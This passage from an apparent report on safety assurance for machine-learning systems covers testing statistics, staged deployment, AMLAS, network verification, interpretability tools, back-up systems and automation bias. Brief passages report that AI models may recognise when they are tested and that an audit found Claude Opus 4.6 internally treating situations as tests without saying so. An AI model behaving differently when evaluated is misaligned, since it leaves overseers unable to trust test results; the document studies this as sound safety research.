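All of these results assume that the trials are a random sample of the demands the system will meet in use. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that using a system "randomly" doesn't achieve this, because testers have to sample from an accurate description of how often each kind of demand occurs. Even a perfectly random sample contains few examples of anything rare. If one pedestrian in a hundred wears reflective strips, a test with 3,000 pedestrians includes about thirty who do. If every trial is clean, the test rules out overall failure rates above one in a thousand, but for that group it only rules out rates above about one in ten. *CUBICS* (2026) addresses this by estimating a separate failure probability for each driving situation. A further difficulty is that a general-purpose AI model may be able to tell when it is being tested, in which case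 its behaviour in the test may not be a sample of its behaviour in use.

Somebody also has to judge correctly whether each trial was a success, which can be hard. If a safety monitor makes a car brake and nothing bad happens, the monitor may have prevented a crash or may have braked for no reason. Salako and Muhammad explain that analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, including how other road users would have reacted, and that the answer depends on the simulation the analysts use. Salako and Muhammad's calculations assume that analysts get this right.

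Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt was now whether the simulator and the program that marks the results could be trusted. A billion simulated hours without a failure are weak evidence of reliability if the simulator leaves out a situation that would cause one. The lowest failure rate that statistical testing can support depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. Littlewood and Strigini reject a common reading of their earlier paper, that testing can never support a claim better than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

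Independence is perhaps the easiest assumption to break by accident. At ten images a second, a camera collects 3,000 images in five minutes, but they may show only two or three people. Five minutes without a miss therefore doesn't show that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in a thousand. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe why failures tend to cluster. A sudden change in driving conditions can cause a series of mistakes, and one failure can corrupt a program's internal state and cause more.

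If failures might cluster, a longer run without any can even lower confidence in a system. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, an assessor has some doubt about independence. As the clean run gets longer, worst-case confidence in the system rises at first, then falls and eventually approaches zero. A reliable system would produce a very long clean run, but so would an unreliable one that rarely failed in easy conditions, if the conditions stayed easy. Salako and Zhao find that in some cases an assessor should be less confident after no failures than after a few, presumably because isolated failures are evidence against clustering. They also find cases in which assuming independence does no harm, so it is worth checking how much a particular claim depends on that assumption.

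Finally, the system and its surroundings have to stay the same. Fixing a fault changes the system, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix could make it worse by any amount. They see no way to rule this out except running the new version for a long time. Fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because testing tends to reveal the most frequent ones first. Developers of one command and control system repaired it after each failure. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times.

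Evidence from before an update supports trust in the new version only as far as people can justify believing that it is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues suppose that the car that needed 69 million clean miles has driven them when the company releases new software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further testing. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor had a strong belief about the old version's safety and has only a weaker, comparative belief about the new one. The same figures apply if the company keeps the same software but moves the cars to another city. If developers retrain a model every few weeks, even 19 million miles is hard to drive between updates.

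### When the log leaves out the type of failure

A log that records failures without their type can also mislead an assessor, even when the claim is only about the total number of failures and the assessor uses a method designed to be cautious. Salako and Muhammad study a monitor that checks a self-driving car's planned manoeuvres and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing something dangerous, and a coarse log does not distinguish between the two.

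In their example, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor fails less often than about once in nine billion decisions. While there are no failures, the assessor reaches 95% confidence in a slightly weaker bound after the same number of decisions with either a coarse or a detailed log. After about 900 billion clean decisions, the monitor fails once and confidence drops. Confidence calculated from the coarse log returns to 95% after roughly ten billion more clean decisions, whereas confidence calculated from the detailed log takes about ten trillion, a thousand times as many.

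Even this figure relies on a belief that each type of failure has some minimum probability. If the assessor can't justify that minimum, no number of clean decisions is enough. A thoroughly sceptical assessor can suppose that a good monitor never makes the type of error this one has just made, so a single such error proves that the monitor is not good. If the log doesn't record the type of error, the calculation can't account for this possibility, and the result is too optimistic.

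Nobody has to hold such an extreme belief, and Salako and Muhammad chose their targets for illustration. Even so, conservative Bayesian inference is meant to give the worst result compatible with the evidence, and with a coarse log it doesn't. For assessors who have only a coarse log, they suggest repeating the calculation for every possible division of the failures between the two types and keeping the lowest answer. More generally, the worst prior depends on the evidence, the statistical model and the claim, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) emphasises. An assumption that is cautious for one claim may therefore be far too optimistic for another.

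### Deployment in stages

A company can put a few vehicles on the road before it has a lifetime's worth of evidence, use their record to justify adding a few more, and continue in this way. This is called bootstrapping, and Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to work out how quickly a fleet can grow.

They define a "confidence horizon" as the amount of future operation for which the chance of having no accident stays above a chosen level. With 92% prior confidence that the vehicles have no dangerous faults, and a chosen level of 95%, the horizon is five times the distance already driven. A fleet of constant size that has run safely for two months can then run for ten more with a 95% chance of having no accident.

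The horizon shrinks in calendar time when the fleet grows. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, the total distance driven increases with the square of time. A horizon of five times the past distance brings the total to six times that distance, which the fleet reaches in √6 ≈ 2.45 times the original period. A year of safe operation therefore justifies about another year and a half instead of another five years. A manager can slow production if the horizon gets too short. In one example, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, which cuts the horizon to ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never drops below about fifteen months.

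Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to have much confidence that ordinary self-driving cars have no faults. Their approximation for early road tests starts from 80% confidence that the cars have less than one accident per 100 million kilometres. If a 90% chance of no accident is good enough, one car can drive for a month, then three cars for the next month and nine for the month after. The approximation holds only for about the first million kilometres.

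Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same idea to systems that must fail less than once in a billion hours. That target covers the whole life of every copy. In the first year there are few copies, so it may be enough to expect no failure in 100,000 hours. With 95% prior confidence, this would take 10,000 hours of testing, which ten test rigs could complete in six weeks. But the guaranteed chance of no failure is then 96.4%, which leaves a risk of up to about 1 in 28. For a failure that could bring down an airliner, an assessor would surely want a much stronger prior.

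Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, argues in *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) that bootstrapping puts other road users at undue risk. Koopman objects to it whether it relies on test mileage alone or starts from the belief that a system is "probably perfect", and thinks phased software updates have the same problem. A clean record on a few cars is weak evidence, and the people who bear the risk while the company collects more evidence have usually not agreed to take part.

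Bloomfield and Rushby accept the objection when companies rely only on tests and accumulated experience. They say Koopman accepts bootstrapping when it starts from justified prior confidence. They also concede that early users face a higher estimated risk than later ones, but consider this ethically sound if the risk is tolerable at every stage and operating experience then lowers the estimate further.

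This reply works well for an aircraft control system if reviewers can understand its design, because that gives them a basis for the prior. It works much less well for a car that depends on learned perception. Staging can help the company discover a fault while few cars are on the road, but it doesn't make a fault less likely, and it helps only if the company stops or repairs the cars when something goes wrong. Koopman would rather bootstrap on the safety case than on mileage. Bishop and colleagues describe a related proposal by Koopman and others, in which developers keep updating the safety case with data from operation. The data include accidents and earlier warning signs such as near misses, which can show that part of the argument is wrong before anyone is hurt.

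## Evidence from design, mathematical proof and back-up systems

Tests alone can't show that the most dangerous failures are rare enough, so an assessor needs some confidence in a system before testing starts. That confidence could come from records of how developers built the system, mathematical proofs about it, or an understanding of its internals. Designers can also add a back-up so that less depends on the learned component.

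### Development records

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a learned component while developing the component itself. SMIRK's makers followed it, and other researchers have applied it to a wildfire alert system and to a program that recommends treatment doses for sepsis. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate its six stages with a detector for stop signs:

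1. Scoping produces safety requirements for the component. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of one, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of images, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. The claim is that the component meets these requirements in a described environment. AMLAS assumes that the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle identified the right requirements.
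2. Requirements assurance turns these into targets for a model. The example uses a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes. Expert reviews or simulations support the claim that the targets capture the original requirements. It remains open how to choose a metric that does so.
3. Data management produces three data sets, for development, internal testing and final verification, and a log of how the team made them. These support the claim that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They can be complete only with respect to the conditions that somebody thought to list.
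4. Model learning produces the model, a log of design decisions and the internal test results. They support the claim that the developers chose and trained the model appropriately. They leave open how it handles data that played no part in choosing it.
5. Verification produces results on data that the developers have never seen, and sometimes proofs. The claim is that the model meets its targets on new inputs, but for most real systems the data can't cover every situation.
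6. Deployment produces a log of assumptions and the results of tests on the vehicle's own hardware. They support the claim that the component still meets its requirements once installed. Whether the assumptions stay true is a question for monitoring throughout the system's life.

The second stage shows how easily a requirement can change when it is translated into a metric. A detector that found only 90% of the signs, with no false alarms and perfect boxes, would have a mean average precision of about 0.90 and would pass, although the original requirement was 95%. Paterson and colleagues say developers must show that their threshold satisfies all the original requirements, and they list the choice of precise metrics among the method's open questions.

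The data stage has a different problem. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, but it leaves out falling snow. These levels make 1,728 combinations, and developers are supposed to collect images of every viable one. The team in the example has too few images of heavy rain and makes synthetic ones, so someone then has to show that the synthetic rain looks enough like real rain.

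Verification data deliberately overrepresent difficult cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog at dusk. This is a good way to find faults, but the images aren't a random sample of what the car will meet, so an assessor can't apply the 3/p rule to the results. They need a separate test on representative data to estimate a failure rate.

Deployment can change the component. The vehicle in the example needs a lighter software library that stores the model's parameters less precisely, so the team has to repeat its verification on the vehicle's computer. Using a system can also reveal hazards that nobody identified at the start. When clinicians began using an AI system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, its safety team found that the system could correctly detect a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team had to go back to the hazard analysis.

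Even flawless records would not show how often the detector fails. Training involves chance, so running the same procedure twice on the same data produces two different models. Paterson and colleagues describe a team that trains many candidate models and picks one of those that pass the internal test. Most of the records would be the same whichever candidate the team picked, but the candidates' failure rates differ.

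Conventional software has a similar gap, including in aviation, whose standards rely heavily on the development process. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, note that some techniques eliminate whole classes of fault and others improve reliability. But engineers know very little about how much these techniques help on average, and generally nothing about how much they helped a particular system.

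Development records are more useful for rejecting a system than for approving one. If the log shows no images taken in heavy rain, the case for letting the system drive in heavy rain fails, however good the test results look.

### Proving that small changes don't matter

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which no test can do. Researchers who verify neural networks mostly study local robustness. A network f is locally robust at an input x, with radius ε, if

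f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ such that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

Here f(x) is the class the network assigns to x, and xᵢ is the value of pixel i. In words, no combination of changes of up to ε per pixel can alter the classification.

The simplest method of proof replaces each number with an interval. Take a toy pedestrian detector with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
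- score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.45

A positive score means "pedestrian". If the pixels are 0.6 and 0.4, the neurons give 1.0 and 0.2, so the score is 0.35. To prove that the detector is robust at this input with ε = 0.05, carry the intervals through the network:

1. x₁ is between 0.55 and 0.65, and x₂ is between 0.35 and 0.45.
2. h₁ is between 0.55 + 0.35 = 0.90 and 0.65 + 0.45 = 1.10.
3. h₂ is between 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 and 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30.
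4. The score is at least 0.90 − 0.30 − 0.45 = 0.15.

The score is always positive, so the detector is robust.

With ε = 0.1, the same steps give a minimum score of −0.05, which doesn't show whether the detector is robust. The calculation combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, but these can't occur together, because one needs x₁ to be 0.5 and the other needs it to be 0.7. Splitting the range of x₁ in two solves this. The score is at least 0.05 when x₁ is between 0.5 and 0.6, and also when it is between 0.6 and 0.7, so the detector is robust for ε = 0.1. It isn't robust for ε = 0.2, because the pixels 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of −0.05.

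The best current tools also split problems into cases. They get tighter bounds by tracking how each neuron depends on the inputs, which in the toy example would show that x₁ cancels out. In a large network, the number of cases can grow so fast that the tool runs out of time.

### What current tools can prove

Tools for verifying neural networks compete every year. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in its main track, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In July 2026, 13 tools took part and the main track had 24 sets, with 3,373 problems in total. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 of the properties and found counterexamples to another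 1,182, which left about 6% unresolved.

This success rate is weak evidence about large networks, because the networks in the problems vary enormously in size. One set uses 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 13,000 parameters each. Another uses a 138-million-parameter image classifier, but some of the set's 18 problems allow changes to only a single pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, appear in a set of image classifiers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. These classifiers label only about 60% of images correctly, and were kept shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify.

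A set based on six image classifiers gives a better idea of what tools can prove. The classifiers' developer used training methods designed to make robustness easier to prove, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Results for three of the classifiers were:

| Test images | Permitted change to each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255 | Classified correctly | Classified correctly and proved robust |
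|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes, 32 × 32 pixels) | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes, 64 × 64 pixels) | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Ordinary classifiers score well above 95% on CIFAR-10, so provable robustness greatly reduces accuracy. A pedestrian detector that misclassified 43% of images would be useless, even with a proof of robustness. Time is also a constraint, since 5% of the 60,000 attempts reached the limit without an answer.

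The tools can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and gave none. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. They include some problems with known answers to catch such errors, and eventually want every tool to produce proofs that others can check. Rounding can also undermine a proof, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic and the computer that runs the network doesn't use it.

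### No formula for a pedestrian

A bigger limitation is that a detector can be robust and still miss pedestrians. A detector that always answered "no pedestrian" would be robust for every image at every radius. Robustness is useful only when a person has labelled the original image correctly, and it then extends that label to nearly identical images. If a pedestrian takes one step, many pixels change by far more than 2 parts in 255, and the proof no longer applies. Proofs for 10,000 images therefore cover only a tiny region around each image.

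Engineers want to prove that the detector outputs "pedestrian" whenever an image shows one. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of such a requirement, in which the component must identify pedestrians "on or close to the crossing in their correct position" at 50 metres from the crossing. A verification tool would need this written as a mathematical condition on pixel values, and nobody knows how to write one that covers people in raincoats, people pushing bicycles and people half hidden by a van. Anyone who could write that condition could use it as the detector, without machine learning. A second neural network could be used in place of the condition, but the proof would then show only that the two networks agree.

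Researchers can get closer to realistic changes by modelling them. Paterson and colleagues suggest proving that the stop-sign detector tolerates simulated fog up to a certain density, then comparing that density with the fog the car is likely to meet. One competition set covers movements of an indoor robot's camera, but the movements in its examples are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set tests a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. Its designers put an image generator in front of the controller so that the tools can work with the aircraft's position and heading instead of raw pixels. All these proofs depend on a realistic model of the world, so AMLAS requires a separate argument that the formal model represents both the network and its environment.

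Proof is much more useful when the inputs have a physical meaning. The collision-avoidance networks take five numbers that describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can write a requirement as a range for each number and a condition on the resulting advice. A network that predicts how long an aircraft part will last should predict a shorter life when the part shows more wear, and that requirement is also easy to express. Other problems involve small controllers with two to six inputs, where the task is to determine whether a safety property holds everywhere in a bounded set of states. A proof of that property would be strong evidence for a safety case if the equations for the controlled machine are accurate.

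### Reading the network's internals

If reviewers could read a network as they read conventional code, they could look for faults without needing a formula for "pedestrian". They might find a group of neurons that suppresses detections when it responds to reflective strips. Some AI companies have teams that try to work out how networks reach their outputs. This differs from writing the explanations that products show to users, because a reviewer needs to know what the network really does.

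Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team had largely turned to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while translating its internal activity into text is proving easier. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

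Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe it as a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards solving practical problems directly.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one tool of this kind, which uses two copies of a language model. One copy learns to describe a snapshot of the model's internal activity in words, and the other reconstructs the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions have to contain information about the activity, but it doesn't directly reward them for being true or easy to understand.

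The tool was still useful when Anthropic audited its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test, although its output didn't mention this. This undermines any claim that test results predict behaviour in use. The researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods, which was necessary because a fluent description can be wrong.

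For assurance, finding a problem in this way is much stronger evidence than finding nothing. A problem that other methods confirm can refute a claim about the model. Finding nothing supports the claim only to the extent that evaluators know how often the tool misses problems of that kind.

Some researchers still seek fuller explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that networks are far easier to interpret than researchers thought. Many researchers had been persuaded that networks mix unrelated concepts arbitrarily by examples such as a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes much of the confusion to fixable features of early models and to weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of that early model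 were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% were. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that neurons in language models can be described concisely and that researchers can predict when they fire.

If this holds up, reviewers could recover part of what they lost with machine learning, especially the ability to search for unwanted extras. They would still have to justify a claim about the whole network using descriptions of single neurons. Knowing what a neuron usually responds to doesn't establish an upper limit on how often millions of neurons together will miss a pedestrian.

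### A simple back-up for a complex system

None of this evidence puts a strong bound on a large network's failures, so it makes sense to ask how much a back-up could contribute. Littlewood and Rushby answered this for conventional systems, prompted by Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor alone. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so the requirement was only that it fail less than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

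Experiments have repeatedly shown that separately developed programs don't fail independently, because some demands are harder than others. When one program fails, the demand was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too. Multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities therefore underestimates how often both fail together. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, both will fail together more often than once in a million.

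Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking a different question about the simple system. They ask how likely it is to be imperfect, where "perfect" means that no design fault will ever cause it to fail dangerously, however long it runs. Call the complex system A and the simple one B:

1. The pair fails on a demand only if both A and B fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. The probability that the pair fails is therefore no higher than the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
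3. B's perfection doesn't depend on which demand arrives. If A fails, that suggests that the demand was hard, but it reveals nothing about whether B has a fault.
4. For given values of the two probabilities, these events are therefore independent, and we can multiply:

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the pair fails at most once in 100,000 demands (10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵). The bound is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect B would fail on every demand on which A fails. It also reduces the testing needed, since about 3,000 demands without a failure are enough to support the claim about A, while showing the same bound by testing the pair directly would take about 300,000.

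The figure for B needs a different type of evidence. Littlewood and Rushby suggest a formal specification that people have good reason to believe, a proof that the program meets it, and tests without failures. This is realistic only for a very simple system. Their definition of perfection also covers the whole design, so a radar-based back-up would be imperfect if its radar couldn't detect some pedestrians, even if its software had no bugs.

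An assessor doesn't know the two probabilities exactly, and the uncertainties about them may be linked. Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that both are practically zero or that both are twice the figures above. The averages are still 10⁻³ and 10⁻², but the expected value of their product is 2 × 10⁻⁵, double the original figure. This might happen if the same engineers identified the hazards for both systems and could have overlooked a hazard. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, address this difficulty, which the bound leaves unsolved.

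A fault in anything the two systems share can also make both fail. Some parts of Airbus's flight controls use diverse software, and Littlewood and Rushby knew of no critical failure in those parts. But in 2008 an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth in Australia because of a poor algorithm for filtering sensor data, and that algorithm had no diverse back-up.

A back-up can also act when it shouldn't. If either of two systems can shut down a reactor, a missed shutdown is less likely but a needless one is more likely. That is usually acceptable at a power station, because a stopped reactor is in a safe state, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason may cause a crash.

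### Why two neural networks are not enough

A second neural network would be a convenient back-up, since it could recognise pedestrians too. Suppose 1% of images are hard, and each network fails on half of the hard images and none of the easy ones. Each network then fails on 0.5% of images. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025% of images.

But the same images are hard for both networks. Even if their failures on those images are unrelated, both fail on a quarter of them, which is 0.25% of all images and a hundred times the estimate that assumes independent failures. The second network has only halved the number of failures, and it would not reduce them at all if it failed on exactly the same images as the first.

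Learned components can struggle with the same cases for many reasons. They may be trained on similar data that lacks the same rare situations, and darkness or rain degrades the image for all of them. In the IIHS tests, the Honda and the Mazda both failed to slow for a dummy in reflective strips, although different companies built them. A car running both systems would also have hit the dummy. Adding the Subaru's system would have helped, so diversity can be valuable, but nobody could have known which pair to choose without testing the systems on that clothing.

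The Littlewood-Rushby bound doesn't help with this design, because it requires some chance that the back-up is perfect, and a network that recognises pedestrians almost certainly isn't. If the probability of imperfection is 1, the bound on the pair is the failure rate of the main system. The back-up may still prevent many accidents, but an assessor can count that benefit only by testing the two systems together, which again requires the 300,000 demands.

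The same is true of a simple monitor that gets its list of pedestrians from a neural network, because it misses everyone the network misses, even if its own code is perfect. The monitor can still catch other mistakes, such as a planning program that fails to brake for a pedestrian who is on the list, and the bound could apply to those mistakes.

### What a narrow operating domain adds

Restricting where a system operates can remove the need for learned perception in the back-up. In a fenced yard with slow vehicles, a laser scanner can stop a vehicle for any object in its path. It doesn't have to distinguish a person from a pallet, and an unnecessary stop delays the vehicle by only a few seconds. Engineers can specify and check such a back-up thoroughly enough to argue that it may be perfect, at least for objects that the scanner can detect. The guidance by Hawkins and colleagues allows less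 demanding requirements for a learned component when conventional components like this one provide redundancy.

A narrow domain also makes other evidence easier to collect. If the stop-sign detector only has to work in dry, clear weather and normal light, its 1,728 combinations of conditions shrink to 36.

Restricting the domain also makes two neural networks safer, but not more independent. If a restriction removes nine-tenths of the hard images in the earlier example, both networks fail together on about 0.025% of images instead of 0.25%. Each network now fails on about 0.05% of images. Multiplying those two rates, as if the failures were independent, gives 0.000025%, a thousandth of the true figure. The relative error from multiplying is therefore larger in the narrower domain, even though the system is safer.

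All these benefits depend on the system staying within its domain, and something has to check that it does. A fence or a speed limiter can enforce some limits without machine learning. Limits such as "clear weather" and "no unfamiliar objects" are much harder to enforce. SMIRK uses a second neural network to reject unfamiliar images, so the evidence that it stays within its domain depends partly on another learned component.

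## Experiments on explanations and human supervision

A person can also serve as the back-up for a learned component. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, an attentive driver can still brake, and a radiologist can overrule software that misses a cancer. A safety case that relies on such a person needs an estimate of the share of the system's errors they catch. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 cases. If its supervisor catches 90% of these errors, one case in 10,000 still goes wrong, compared with six in 10,000 if the supervisor catches 40%. Researchers have measured such rates in experiments, and many of the results are discouraging.

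### Measuring appropriate reliance

People rely on a system appropriately when they follow its correct advice and reject its wrong advice. Researchers measure the two rates separately, using tasks with known answers.

Counting how often people agree with an AI system isn't enough to measure their reliance on it, because they might have reached the same answer alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 experiments, and in 20 of them participants answered first, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. This lets researchers look only at cases where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was right, they count how often people switched to its answer, and when it was wrong, how often people kept their own. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes how to estimate similar rates when participants see the advice from the start, by comparing them with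 a group that had no AI.

A trust questionnaire measures a person's attitude toward the system as a whole. Two supervisors could give a system the same trust rating even if one caught nine in ten of its errors and the other caught one in ten. People may also report high trust in a system because it tends to agree with them.

### When accuracy rises and more errors get through

Suppose a program advises people on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right about 80 of them. Its designers then add explanations, with these results:

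| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed, out of 80 | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 14 |

With explanations, people's accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, but they also accept four more of the program's errors. The explanations make them more willing to agree with the program, which improves accuracy because the program is usually right. Someone who accepted all its advice would be right 80% of the time and catch no errors. If rejecting good advice wastes a few minutes and accepting bad advice can kill someone, the explanations have made the system more dangerous.

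In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found this pattern among 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details, with an explanation for each. The second group made more correct decisions (66.9% against 61.8%) because it followed more of the correct advice (77.4% against 67.8%). But it rejected only 35.4% of the wrong advice, compared with 43.8% in the first group.

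When the separate verdicts agreed, participants who could see the agreement rejected only 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% for participants who couldn't see it. The agreement was no reason for confidence, because the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether or not its verdicts agreed. All the verdicts also came from the same model. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

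### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Mishra and colleagues also measured the effect of explanations separately. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Radiologists know much more about their task than most car buyers, so they might make better use of explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Radiologists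 who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group with little or no explanation.

The paper attributes this success to the radiologists' ability to spot errors in the reasoning, but its figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the lists. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses 30% of the time. With little or no explanation, they followed wrong diagnoses 25% to 31% of the time, so the reasoning didn't noticeably help them reject errors. With the lists, they followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. These comparisons rest on only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format.

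The step-by-step group had other advantages, since asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80% and radiologists were somewhat more likely to follow it when it was right. These radiologists followed correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning contained errors (94%) as when it was sound (91%), so they may not have been judging the diagnosis by the reasoning. Radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful, so their ratings alone would not have shown that the lists were dangerous.

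Older experiments found similar effects. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In 2025, Kim and colleagues found the same for answers from language models. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency. This makes sense because explaining how a model valued a car adds no new facts about the car, whereas a link to its repair record might.

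### Whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the model's output. Experiments on users can't establish that an explanation is faithful, because it can be useful without being so. For example, it might direct a radiologist to a real tumour that played no part in the model's diagnosis. A faithful explanation can do harm if it describes bad reasoning that a radiologist finds convincing.

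One way to test faithfulness is to change whatever the explanation cites and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Lumbroso proposes a test of this kind for the records that AI agents keep of their decisions. Suppose a coding agent has to choose between two versions of a file. It keeps the newer one and explains that the older one refers to a part of the program that no longer exists. A test could go as follows:

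1. A tester moves the outdated reference from the older version to the newer one and changes nothing else.
2. A reader who has seen the agent's explanation predicts that it will now keep the older version.
3. The tester runs the agent again. If it still keeps the newer version, the explanation has failed the test, and the agent may simply prefer newer files.

Repeating this for many decisions shows how often the explanations lead to correct predictions. The testers should also ask some readers to predict without the explanations, since many choices are easy to guess. A good score shows that the explanations predict behaviour under the changes the testers tried. It doesn't show that the agent's reasons are good, and Lumbroso doesn't claim that the test reveals what the agent really computed.

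If a safety case uses explanations to show how a model works, it needs evidence that they are faithful. If it uses them to help a supervisor, it needs evidence that the supervisor catches more errors with them.

### Automation bias among professionals

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard evidence against them. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

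A study published in July 2026 tested how a commercial AI tool for reading mammograms affected the people using it. Ten readers interpreted 60 cases without the tool and, six weeks later, with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, of the cancers that the tool missed, the median reader detected 71% without the tool but only 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that readers examined these images slightly less actively when they had the tool.

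Readers coped better with false alarms. When the tool flagged something suspicious in a healthy patient, they correctly cleared 39% of cases, compared with 21% when they read the same cases without it. A false alarm gives the reader a specific place to examine, but a missed cancer produces no prompt, which readers may take as reassurance. SMIRK's most dangerous error, missing a pedestrian, also produces no prompt, and the car keeps going.

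AI can still improve results on average. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes a 2025 study in which 12 radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI than without it. As in the worked example, accuracy can improve even if people catch fewer of the AI's errors.

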